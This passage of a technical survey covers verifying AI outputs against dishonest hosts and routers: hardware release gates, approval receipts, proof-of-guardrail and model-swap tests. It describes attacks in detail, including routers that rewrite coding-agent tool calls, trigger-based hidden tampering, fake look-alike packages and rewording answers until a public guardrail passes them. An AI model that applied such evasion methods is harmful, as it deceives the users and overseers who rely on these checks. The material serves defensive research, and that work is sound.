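The gate in Das's draft covers only occasional privileged requests. It does not check ordinary answers, and Das concedes that most known copying of models has used only those. The mechanism would work equally well if every prescription or piece of exploit code were a candidate release, but that would go beyond the draft, and a gate for all traffic would have to handle far more volume.

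The accompanying software is a small Python program with an SQLite database. It passes its 14 tests, which include replay, concurrent requests and a changed destination. It has never run on a graphics processor or in protected hardware. The database survives an ordinary restart, but an attacker who restores the whole disk from an earlier snapshot also restores the old count, so the program fails the snapshot test in Das's example. Its status report correctly lists rollback protection and control of other exits as "false".

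Das acknowledges that an insider who fully controls the host's software, or physically possesses the graphics processor, can generally get around the gate. A dishonest host has this access, so the design helps against it only to the extent that the protected hardware withstands its attacks, including those on the chip and its firmware. If the gate runs as ordinary software, it restrains customers but not the host.

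### A guard that the host cannot open

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the final barrier into the chip design. Two servers jointly run a model on data that neither host can read. Each server holds a random-looking share of every number, and both shares are needed to recover its value. Function secret sharing similarly splits a function into two keys, neither of which reveals anything about the function on its own. A small protected module sits beside the cache of each server's graphics processor. Everything else on one of the servers, including its operating system and graphics processor, may be malicious.

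A malicious host can ask for results before the module has finished checking them. The module therefore moves each operation through a fixed sequence:

new → reserved → prepared → frozen → verified → consumed → released

A *release guard*, a small circuit in front of the module's output, blocks the output until the operation has passed through the "verified" state. The signal that controls the guard comes from the protected checker and the module's own ledger. If the signal came from a register that the driver software could write to, the host could write "verified" there itself.

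In the "frozen" state, the module has copied the exact bytes into its own storage, and it then checks and uses only that copy. This prevents the kind of swap that changed the outputs in the Intel model-file experiment. An output gate must likewise encrypt the exact bytes it checked.

A failed check cancels the whole session and holds back every waiting output. Das prefers to block only the affected release so that other customers keep their service. Cancelling the whole session makes it easy for a host to stop everything, but a host can already do that by cutting the power.

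The two designs also treat a restart differently. Xue and colleagues require either a trusted counter or permanently erasing the old key, followed by a freshly attested session. Erasing the key makes old messages useless, which is enough for them because their one-time random values belong to a single session, but it would not be enough for Das's partner company, whose allowance of 100 has to carry over from before the restart.

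Using a calibrated model of the hardware, the researchers estimate that the circuits that defend against a malicious host would take up 0.145 square millimeters on a 7-nanometer chip. They estimate that running BERT-Base, a small language model, would take 2.7 times as long as in an earlier design that assumes both hosts follow the protocol. The security proof assumes at most one malicious host, so it would not cover two servers run by the same dishonest cloud company.

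The guard verifies that the computation was correct and that the recipient is authorized. It would almost certainly catch the host tampering with the arithmetic to change 5 mg to 50 mg, but it would let 50 mg through if the model itself had proposed it.

### Moving an existing gate into protected hardware

Language Model Security Modules, a system from Zhang and colleagues, has a gate that judges content, but the system assumes an honest host. The researchers removed the observations that a check needed in 416 test requests, and the gate sent a fixed refusal every time. The gate therefore protects against accidents, such as a speed optimization that silently skips a check, but a dishonest host could edit the record of which checks ran.

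Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gate and its records could run in trusted hardware. To protect against a dishonest host, the model and the serving software must also run there. The gate's evidence comes from the model's internal activity, which the serving software captures as it generates the text. If that software ran outside the trusted hardware, the host could give the gate evidence from a harmless request, and could read the answer whatever the gate decided.

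That looks feasible for small models, because *OpenPcc* already runs vLLM, the same serving software, inside protected hardware. But neither paper tests the combination, and Zhang and colleagues' version does not yet support splitting a model across several graphics processors, which the largest models require.

If the gate uses a separate classifier to read the finished text, the classifier's weights must also go inside the protected hardware, and the measured code must verify them. A check on the main model's internal activity needs only a small addition to that model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a standard set of harmful requests, such a check let through harmful content 1.7% of the time, against 3.3% for Llama Guard 3, a widely used text classifier. It also wrongly refused more harmless requests, 3.1% against 1.1%. Using both cut harmful releases to 0.5%, with 3.3% of harmless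 requests refused.

### What happens to streaming

Chatbots usually show an answer as the model generates it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A gate that must approve the whole answer prevents this. Zhang and colleagues' gate holds the full response until generation ends, so a refusal can discard all of it. At 50 tokens a second, a reader would wait 12 seconds before seeing any of a 600-token answer.

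The gate could release the answer in pieces instead. Das allows a stream to consist of bounded chunks, each within the authority for that stream. Zhang and colleagues note that a gate needs to hold a token only until the checks that cover it have finished. But if the gate later refuses to release more, it cannot withdraw the tokens it has already sent, and once the consumer has decrypted them, no hardware at the host can undo the release.

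How much text gets out depends on when the checks run. One of Zhang and colleagues' policies checks once, after 64 tokens. At the same speed, the reader would wait about 1.3 seconds, and all later text would be released unchecked, even if the answer turned harmful at token 200. Another policy checks after every token and typically intervenes after 14. It let 5.5% of attacks succeed, compared with 3.3% for the single check, and refused more harmless requests. Both results come from a gate that held the full response. With streaming, the opening of many refused answers would also have reached the reader.

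The gate has to judge each new chunk together with everything before it, because a recipe can consist of sentences that each look harmless. It also has to look up the current epoch for each chunk. Das points out that if the gate checks permission only when a stream begins, a permission that the operator cancels halfway through may keep working until the end.

There is little reason to stream the prescription assistant's output. A pharmacy gains nothing from watching a draft appear, and a fragment can be dangerous because "10 mg" might appear before "once a week". The first few words of hazardous instructions are often harmless, but sometimes the key information is the name of one chemical. Holding the whole answer is the safer default there too, although it slows the service for legitimate users.

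*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a router in protected hardware that passes requests to model providers. The paper notes that a coding agent may act on an early part of a response before the rest arrives. An integrity check at the end would come too late. The router protects each chunk in transit, so the host cannot alter one unnoticed, but an unaltered chunk may still contain a harmful command. If a program reads the output, the gate should hold each command until it is complete and approved, even if the gate streams the surrounding text.

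## What can a consumer detect without evidence from the host?

A gate in protected hardware helps a consumer only if the host installs one. Otherwise the consumer receives text with no attestation or signature, and has to judge the host by the text alone. The best field evidence on how well this works comes from *routers*, services that forward each request to a company that runs the requested model. People use routers to reach many models through one account, to save money, or to get models that the makers don't sell in their country.

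A router decrypts each request, reads it and encrypts it again for the next company, then does the same with the answer on the way back. It can therefore read, alter or withhold an answer just as a dishonest host can, even when the company running the model is honest. Routers also form chains, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that a client typically configures only the first router and cannot see the others.

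### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the paper, the researchers connected each router to a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands, on an isolated test machine. They carried out every *tool call* (an instruction to run a command, install a package or change a file) that came back and monitored the machine. They also let the routers see login details for cloud accounts and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, to find out whether anyone would use them.

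Nine routers, one paid and eight free, rewrote a tool call to run a command or install a package that the attacker controlled. Seventeen free routers received planted cloud credentials that somebody later used. One router emptied a test wallet that held less than $50.

Two of the nine routers hid their tampering. One did not tamper with the first 50 requests, so a consumer who tried it out with ten would have found nothing wrong. The other tampered only with sessions that ran every command without asking the user, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. Liu and colleagues warn that other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off.

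The sample comes from the cheap end of the market, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and leaves out enterprise services, so it doesn't show how often large cloud companies tamper with answers. But choosing a reputable router may not be enough, since that router could pass requests to a worse one. When the researchers set up decoy routers with weak security, other people's relays began sending traffic through them. Of the 440 coding sessions that passed through the decoys, 401 were set to approve every command automatically.

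None of the checks in this section can detect copying, because copying leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers found out about the copied credentials only because a planted credential raises an alarm when somebody uses it. Hazardous instructions raise no such alarm, so a consumer can't tell from the output whether the host kept a copy. At best, checking the text helps with acceptance control.

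### Three checks a client can run by itself

Liu and colleagues tested three defenses that need no help from the router or the model's provider. The figures in the blog post come from synthetic examples the researchers generated.

| Defense | Plain rewrites | Look-alike packages | Rewrites on a trigger | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
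| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The policy gate blocks any command that downloads from a website or installs a package, unless the website or package is on an approved list. It did very well against attackers who did not know about it, but those who did could host their program on an approved site, or place a script on the machine beforehand and call it with a harmless-looking command. In a simple test of such attacks, all of them got through.

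The pharmacy's equivalent is a rule that rejects any dose above the drug's maximum. The rule is worth having whoever runs the model, because it also catches the model's own mistakes. It would reject a dose that the host changed from 5 mg to 500 mg, but not one changed from 5 mg to 50 mg if some patients properly take 50 mg.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how suspicious it looks, for example by whether it contains risky shell command patterns. It has no original to compare the call with. Screening missed half of the attacks that substituted a fake package with a similar name, such as "reqeusts" (two letters swapped) for the popular "requests". It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of plain rewrites and almost none of the fake packages.

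The log stores each request and response with a hash and other connection details, using about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. After an incident, a consumer can use it to identify which sessions went through a bad router and which secrets were exposed to that router, but the log doesn't block anything.

### Whitelists and model reviewers

The gate's perfect score depended on the attacks being of the kind it looks for. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand. Some ran hostile programs or stole private data, and others installed bad packages or wrote buggy code. The researchers inserted each call into three real programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per condition. They also varied how well the router disguised the call, from crudely replacing the whole answer to regenerating it with the same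 model so that the call fitted in.

The four coding agents in the study blocked none of the injected calls with their built-in settings, including settings meant to be stricter. In one agent's planning mode, the rule against changing files was only an instruction to the model, so a command that the router inserted after the model had finished still ran. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but those review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too. The attacks also gave users little sign that something was wrong. In the runs where the researchers measured it, the agent's task success rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

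Fu and colleagues then added outside defenses to one of the agents, Claude Code. A whitelist of websites and packages stopped 30.8% to 44.1% of the attacks, depending on the disguise. Model reviewers, which the researchers reached directly rather than through the router, stopped 39.1% to 64.4%. Both defenses also blocked harmless calls, which made up 29.7% to 43.9% of the calls the whitelist blocked and 9.0% to 53.2% of those the reviewers blocked.

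The whitelist probably did so much worse here than in the earlier test because many of the attacks involved neither a website nor a package. If a malicious call edits a file to introduce a bug, there is nothing to check against the whitelist. A reviewer can consider whether the edit makes sense, and a better model would presumably catch more. Still, a reviewer can only judge content, and a plausible prescription for 50 mg looks the same whether the model or the host wrote the number. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewriting the Response Path* that checking content cannot establish where it came from, and propose that providers sign their responses.

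### Can statistics reveal a swapped model?

A host might also run a cheaper model than the one it advertises and keep the difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this among unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 model offerings from three resellers, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their style of answering. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A pharmacy whose prescription assistant ran on such a service would have a serious problem even if nobody meant to harm a patient.

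A drop that large is easy to find with a few hundred test questions. Smaller changes are much harder to detect, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Many of their tests concerned *quantization*, which rounds a model's weights to save memory and computation.

- Classifiers trained to recognize a model's writing could not tell quantized models from the originals. They were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.
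- Asking the model what it is revealed at most its family and maker. A hidden instruction from the host could often change even that answer.
- Exam scores barely moved. Quantizing one large Llama model lowered its score on a common benchmark from 78.17% to 77.84%.
- Comparing answers word for word with a local copy also failed. Even with randomness turned off, honest services never exactly matched the researchers' own copy, because different hardware and software produce small numerical differences.

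Cai and colleagues also examined *model equality testing*, which collects many answers from the service and from a trusted copy and measures how different the two sets are. It then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. For some large models, the test could detect when the host had fully replaced the model with a quantized version. But when the host replaced only 20% of the answers, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest host.

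The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are a stronger signal, but the tester needs a copy of the model to compare them against, and the host can withhold them. A host can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Newer tests detect smaller swaps

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, improved considerably on these results. Their test needs only the text of the answers, plus a copy of the advertised model's weights. It runs each answer through that copy and measures the *surprisal* of each token, which is high when the model considers the token unlikely. Each answer then gets a score:

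z = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(sum of the variances of surprisal)

An answer from the advertised model should score near zero, and a score above 3 is atypical. Honest hosts use different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and these shift all the scores together. The test therefore adjusts its own randomness setting to bring the batch's scores as close to zero overall as possible. It then counts the atypical answers and flags the batch if there are more than honest settings would explain.

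The researchers sent 200 requests per test and replaced 10% of the answers with another model's. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time. Model equality testing, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, detected none of the swaps where the researchers compared the two. The new test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 services the researchers assumed were honest. It cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. It missed one close substitute, the previous release of the same model as served by its developer. On long answers, it detected that swap at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model.

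Nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model, but a tester can compare a host's answers with those from the official service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colors. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With 250 requests, estimated to cost five cents or less, the method usually detected when one of 16 models had been completely replaced by another. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 swaps that would have saved a host money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model had not been swapped.

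These tests make it risky for a host to cheat on a large share of its traffic, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to rely on a particular answer. Miao and colleagues note that a mismatch is not enough to identify its cause, because an extra hidden instruction can change the pattern as much as a different model can. A host can also pass by recognizing the test and answering it honestly, and a host that passes today could run a different model tomorrow.

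A host that wants to harm one patient can run the right model and change a single dose in its output. If the host altered one answer in 10,000 at random, a test of 200 requests would have only about a 2% chance of including an altered one. Even then, one atypical answer would not be enough, because *API-TAIL* flags a service only when at least six to nine of the 200 answers are atypical, depending on the setup. It allows for a few because honest services produce them too.

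### Checking the relay before sending the prompt

A consumer has complete control over whether to send the prompt. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* builds on this with AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read or change what passes through it. Only a small relay in protected hardware handles readable text. Accounts, billing and scheduling stay on the operator's ordinary machine.

1. The operator publishes the relay's source code and its measurement in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
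2. The client, or a coding agent working for it, reads the code, builds it, and confirms that the build gives the published measurement.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's computer sends a nonce and asks for an attestation. It checks the hardware's signature, the measurement, the nonce and the certificate of the connection.
4. If any check fails, the program sends nothing. If they all pass, it sends the prompt over that connection.
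5. The relay forwards the prompt unchanged to the model's provider and returns the answer unchanged. The operator can choose among approved providers, but their addresses are part of the measured code, so it cannot redirect the prompt elsewhere.

Checking before sending the prompt matters because a client that checks a signature after receiving the answer has already handed over the prompt. If the prompt contains a patient's records, refusing the answer won't get them back. The same program does the checking and sends the prompt, so nobody has to remember a separate step.

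The relay has 851 lines of code, few enough for a person to read in full. To test whether a review would catch flaws, the researchers planted one in each of ten copies. One coding agent found eight of the flaws and another found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm about the clean version. These results are encouraging, but planted flaws are easier to find than a back door that a skilled author has tried to hide.

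The researchers tried the four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, which were rewriting a command, substituting a fake package, tampering only on a trigger, and copying secrets. All four succeeded against an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS. Attacks that wait for a trigger are no longer a special difficulty, because the operator can never tamper. For a small request, the relay added about 5.7 milliseconds, of which 3.7 came from relaying itself rather than from the protected hardware. Setting up a session took another 12 milliseconds. Few users would notice these delays, since a call to a model takes about a second. A four-megabyte request, which might include images, took an extra 183 milliseconds.

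The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. When an answer streams one token at a time, the sizes reveal roughly how long each token is, and other researchers have reconstructed text from such lengths. A router's operator is especially well placed to do this because it can send its own prompts and learn how known answers look when encrypted. Padding the pieces to a standard size would hide much of this information, but AEGIS does not do so yet. The operator can also still refuse service.

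AEGIS assumes that the protected hardware is sound and that the provider and its model are honest, so it protects against a dishonest router but not a dishonest host. If the company running the prescription model changes 5 mg to 50 mg, the relay will deliver 50 mg. The researchers suggest that the relay could also require an attestation from the next machine and forward prompts only to approved code, but they have not built this. The host would have to run the model in protected hardware.

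Like any check by the consumer, withholding the prompt does not stop someone who wants exploit code. It also works only for whoever sends the prompt. If the patient sends the request and the pharmacy only receives the result, the pharmacy can't tell whether the patient's software checked everything correctly. The pharmacy needs evidence sent with the prescription, such as an approval receipt.

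## How does a consumer verify that an output was approved?

A consumer can require an approval receipt with every output and refuse any output whose receipt is missing or fails a check. For example, a pharmacy can check a prescription without connecting to the protected machine, because the receipt arrives with the prescription. If the host deletes the receipt, the pharmacy does not dispense the medication.

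The protection depends on what the gate signs along with its approval. If it signed only the word "approved", the host could attach that signature to any prescription.

### What the receipt must contain

| Item in the receipt | What the host can do if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Input | Give the gate a medical history that omits the patient's allergy, and get approval for a drug the patient cannot take |
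| Exact output | Attach the receipt for 5 mg to a prescription for 50 mg |
| Gate's code | Run an altered gate that approves everything |
| Policy version | Apply last year's dose limits after a safety warning has lowered them |
| Recipient | Send one approved prescription to two pharmacies, which both fill it |
| Nonce | Present the same receipt to the same pharmacy again |
| Expiry date | Hold back an approved prescription and deliver it months later, when the patient's condition has changed |

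The receipt must also include the verdict, because some gates sign refusals too, and a host could otherwise pass off a signed refusal as an approval.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format that covers most of this list. A program in protected hardware signs hashes of the request, the response and the model's files, together with a measurement of its own code, a policy version and, optionally, a nonce. The format has no field for a recipient or an expiry date. It records when the model finished, so a consumer can reject receipts above a certain age. But if the protected program gets the time from the host, the host could set the clock ahead in January and produce a receipt that looks new in June.

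A nonce from the pharmacy solves several of these problems. When the patient chooses a pharmacy, its system issues a long random order number, which serves as the nonce, and records the date. The patient includes the number in the request, and the gate copies it into the receipt. Other pharmacies don't recognize the number, so they don't fill the prescription, and the chosen pharmacy can check its own records to see how old the order is. Tsyrulnikov requires the nonce to come from whoever checks the receipt, because a nonce chosen by the protected program gives no protection against replay.

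The input is harder to check because the pharmacy has to know what the patient asked before it can confirm that the gate received the same request. The patient's app could send the pharmacy a copy, but the hashes won't match if a clinic's software rewrites the request on the way to the model. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme for signing model answers that pass through several companies. Each trusted intermediary signs a record linking the hash of the request it received to the hash of the one it sent on. These records must form a chain from the patient's original request to the one the model answered, with the same nonce throughout.

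The recorded policy version must be the one the gate used to make its decision. *CATP* (2026), which issues receipts for the actions of AI agents, copies the policy's hash from the record made when the gate decided. If the hash were computed later from the current policy file, and the policy had since changed, an old decision would appear to have followed the new policy.

Some receipts leave out the output. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes one that contains the request's hash, the model's name, the policies applied and an outcome such as "ALLOWED". "ALLOWED" means only that the request could go to the model. An auditor could use the receipt to check a prompt filter, but a host could attach it to any answer.

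Hashes can also leak private information. Someone who knows a patient's name and the usual wording of a request could try every plausible drug and dose until the hash matched. Chueayen suggests hashing with a secret key when this matters, although people without the key then can't check the hash.

### Checking one prescription

With all these items in the receipt, the pharmacy's system would check a prescription as follows.

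1. Look for a receipt. If there is none, or if it contains unknown or repeated fields, refuse the prescription.
2. Check the attestation that came with the receipt, as in the earlier example of an AMD machine. It must show a gate whose measurement is on the pharmacy's list, and it must cover the key that signed this receipt. Make sure nobody has revoked that key.
3. Verify the receipt's signature with that key.
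4. Confirm that the verdict is "approved" and that the pharmacy accepts the policy version.
5. Hash the exact bytes of the prescription and compare the result with the output hash in the receipt.
6. Hash the request that the patient's app sent to the pharmacy and compare it with the input hash.
7. Confirm that the receipt names this pharmacy and contains an order number that it issued for this patient.
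8. In a single database transaction, check that the order number has not expired and that nobody has used it, and mark it as used.
9. Fill the prescription from the bytes hashed in step 5. If any earlier step failed, dispense nothing and contact the prescriber.

Suppose the pharmacy issues an order number on Monday that is valid until Thursday. The assistant drafts a prescription for 5 mg once a day, and the gate approves it. If the host changes the dose to 50 mg, step 5 fails. If the host also edits the receipt to match, step 3 fails. The host could run its own permissive gate on a genuine chip and sign anything with that gate's key, but step 2 would fail because that gate's measurement is not on the pharmacy's list. Step 8 fails for a second copy of the prescription or one that arrives on Friday. If the assistant proposes 50 mg and the genuine gate wrongly approves it, every step succeeds.

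In step 1, the pharmacy should also reject any prescription with repeated fields, because programs differ in how they read them. If a prescription listed the dose twice, as 5 and then as 50, the gate might read 5 and the pharmacy 50, and the hash would still match because the bytes are identical. Chueayen rejects any receipt with repeated fields.

Step 2 connects two pieces of evidence that might each be valid but come from different places. A receipt often contains a public key for checking its own signature, but a host can easily create a key, sign a false receipt with it and include the matching public key. The same mistake can occur with live connections. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and a valid attestation are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an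 attacker who connects to a genuine protected machine, reuses its attestation on a separate connection to the victim, and reads everything sent over both. An attestation that contains only a nonce is open to this attack. Adding the server's certificate prevents it unless the matching private key leaks.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested how much checking more than the signature helps. In 700 calls, the receipt had a valid signature but did not match the message, the receiver, the policy or the recorded state. The software rejected all 700 calls, which a consumer that checked only signatures would have accepted.

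The prototype in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) rehashes the exact bytes and checks for expired records and revoked keys. It detects a nonce reused from an earlier visit only if the consumer keeps a permanent list of used nonces.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working system of this kind for AI agents, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. It addresses the case where a developer offers an agent online and claims that a well-known public guardrail (a filter on its messages and actions) checks everything it does. Users can't tell whether the guardrail really runs. The developer could publish the whole agent, but that would reveal its instructions, which are a trade secret.

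The system proves that the guardrail ran without revealing the agent:

1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings inside an open-source wrapper program, *f*. Every input, tool call and output has to pass through *f*.
2. The protected hardware loads *f* and records its measurement, *m*. Only then does the developer load the private agent, so *m* identifies the guardrail and reveals nothing about the agent.
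3. A user sends a message, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response, *r*.
4. The wrapper asks the hardware for a signed attestation that contains *m* and a commitment to this exchange:

commitment = Hash(x, r)

5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published code, and hashes the message and response to see whether they match the commitment.

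The user's check caught every attempt in tests of three kinds of simulated tampering. Changing a line of the guardrail's code meant that *m* no longer matched in any of 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the attestation made the signature invalid in all 100 trials, and altering the response changed the hash in all 100 trials.

They ran the agent in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of protected hardware, and compared its speed with an ordinary deployment.

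| Task | Ordinary | Protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Answering, safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check by Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Answering, fact-check test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Creating an attestation took another 98 ms, and the user needed about 5 ms to verify it. These delays are acceptable for a chatbot and trivial for a pharmacy. Cost is a bigger obstacle for small developers. The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could otherwise run the agent, mainly because the whole guardrail program has to fit in the enclave's memory.

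The system protects users from the developer but not from a dishonest Amazon, because it relies on Amazon to measure the code correctly. The developer can also read every message and response, so the system provides acceptance control but not containment.

Part of the guardrail also ran outside the protected hardware, because the wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a commercial router. The attestation covers the code that made the call, but the user has to trust OpenRouter and the company behind it to run the right model. Jin and colleagues let the user decide whether to accept this. Given what Liu and colleagues found about cheap routers, a pharmacy would do better to insist that the classifier also run inside the measured environment.

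The public demonstration, a bot on the messaging service Telegram, has a weaker commitment than the main design because it leaves out *x*, so a developer could take a "No" that the guardrail approved for one question and present it as the answer to another. Neither version includes a nonce in the commitment, though users of the main design could add a random number to their own messages.

The demonstration also shows why the consumer has to hash the exact text. In the paper's example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The answer in the chat begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The agent apparently wrote the answer once for the attestation and again for the chat. The two versions give the same advice here, but a user who hashed the displayed answer would correctly get a mismatch,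 because the displayed text is not the text that was attested.

### Why a proof that the guardrail ran is not a proof of safety

The guardrail itself may be inaccurate. On the test set, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and a user could receive a valid proof with each of the 46% it missed. Of the examples it flagged, 41% were safe. The fact checker did better, catching 81% of false answers.

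A malicious developer can exploit these errors. Because the guardrail has to be public for users to check its measurement, the developer can reword a harmful answer and test it on a private copy until it passes. If the errors were independent, a guardrail that misses 46% of unsafe answers would let one through after about two attempts on average. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents valid proofs while misleading its users. They warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

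The unmeasured agent is another weak point. If it can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing *m*. The researchers suggest limiting the private part to text prompts, which contain no code to execute. But a prompt can still be hostile. A developer could secretly tell a prescription assistant to favor one company's drugs, and the proof would remain valid as long as each draft passed the gate. A pharmacy worried about this should require the measured code to check the hash of the model and its instructions too, even if the developer then has to show them to an auditor.

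Jin and colleagues recommend that users demand proofs only for guardrails that experts have tested and endorsed. That seems right, since few users could judge a guardrail by reading its code. For prescriptions, the pharmacy could add its own dose limit, which a developer couldn't disable even if they had tuned answers to pass the public guardrail.

### Answers from a provider that issues no receipts

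Many agents are small programs that call a model through OpenAI's or Anthropic's ordinary service, which returns text without proof of what the model produced. Whoever runs the agent can alter that text. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove what the model returned without requiring the provider to change anything. VET assumes the provider is honest, so it helps against a dishonest agent operator but not against a provider that tampers with its own model's answers.

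Each agent has an *agent identity document*, which lists its model and tools. For each, it gives a web address, hashes of the code that writes the request and reads the reply, and the kind of proof a checker should expect. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so if an operator switches to another model, the agent's identity changes.

For the model's answers, VET uses *web proofs*, which are notarized records of an encrypted web connection:

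1. The agent's operator and an independent *notary* set up the connection to the provider together. Each holds part of the secret, so neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The request and reply pass through. Only the operator can read them.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the record of the exchange.
4. The operator gives the consumer the relevant parts of the record and can hide others, such as an account password.
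5. The consumer checks the notary's signature, confirms that the request and reply fit the identity document, and compares the text it received with the text in the record.

A faster alternative is a *TEE proxy*, a program in protected hardware that forwards the request and signs a record of the response, but it reads both. VeriTrade, the researchers' trading agent, uses a proxy to fetch public market prices and uses web proofs for the model's decisions, which involve secret prompts and account keys. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof and 4.2 seconds with a proxy.

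The paper gives the overhead of web proofs as typically under 3 times the length of a direct call. That holds for short sessions, as the measurements show:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.05× | 1.51× | 3.35× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.09× | 1.37× | 3.67× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.02× | 1.16× | 1.93× |
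| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.00× | 1.77× | 7.89× |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.18× | 1.77× | 6.70× |

By the 32nd message, four of the five models were over 3 times slower. Each request repeats the whole conversation, and a web proof takes longer when there is more text. Summarizing the older messages would reduce the delay. A prescription takes few messages, so the pharmacy would mostly see the smaller slowdowns.

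Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET does not protect against replay, so an operator could present an old answer with its genuine proof. The consumer must also trust the notary, because anyone who obtained its signing key could forge records. Running the notary in protected hardware reduces this risk, but it made a 32-message session about 12% longer. An operator can also choose which genuine answers to show, and a receipt for a single output cannot prevent this.

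A web proof shows that the model wrote the text, but the pharmacy wants to know whether a gate approved it. VET could also prove this if the identity document listed the gate as another component. The pharmacy would then require a second proof, showing that the gate's service received this exact draft and returned an approval.

### Reading a streamed answer before the receipt exists

A receipt that contains the hash of the whole output can't exist until the output is complete. If the model's answer arrives a few words at a time, the consumer reads most of it before they can check that it was approved.

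Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, deal with this in a system for gateways, which, like routers, choose a company to answer each request. The client first sends a contract that states which companies and models may answer, which to try first and when the gateway may switch to another. For example, a client may require provider A and allow provider B only if A times out. A gateway that goes straight to B breaks the contract, even though B is on the list. A program in protected hardware combines the contract with the operator's own rules and follows whichever is stricter.

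When the answer ends, the protected program signs a *close-out*, a record of which providers it tried, what each attempt led to, how much text the client should have received and what the request cost. The client's software then makes five checks:

- The key that signed the close-out belongs to the program whose attestation the client accepted.
- The request and contract match the copies that the client kept.
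- The sequence of providers obeys the contract.
- The price follows from the usage the provider reported and the agreed rates.
- The answer is complete, and its hash matches one that the client computed from the text it received.

The client keeps its own copies of the request and the contract because a dishonest gateway could otherwise send a false contract along with a record that satisfies it. When all the checks succeed, the client marks the request as finished in the same step, so one close-out can't confirm the request twice.

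The text is provisional until the close-out arrives with the length and hash of the full text. The protected program encrypts each piece separately, in a way that reveals any change in its content or order, so the words on the screen are genuine. But the gateway can still cut the answer short, which can mislead the reader. For example, it could drop the last sentence of a prescription, "do not combine with blood thinners", and everything the pharmacist read would still be authentic. The pharmacist can detect the omission only by checking the text against the close-out.

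Wang and Tian let an application display text immediately but tell it to wait for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. A pharmacist could read a draft as it arrives, as long as the dispensing system stays locked until the full output is confirmed. Waiting to act does not help with hazardous instructions, because the harm comes from reading them.

The close-out adds very little delay. In tests on one computer without protected hardware, the system added 0.442 ms to the 95th-percentile response time (the time within which 95% of requests finish) when requests came one at a time. Its peak throughput was 10,650 requests a second, 79% of an unprotected gateway's. With 32 requests at once, the client finished checking the close-out within 0.38 ms of the last piece of text in 95% of cases.

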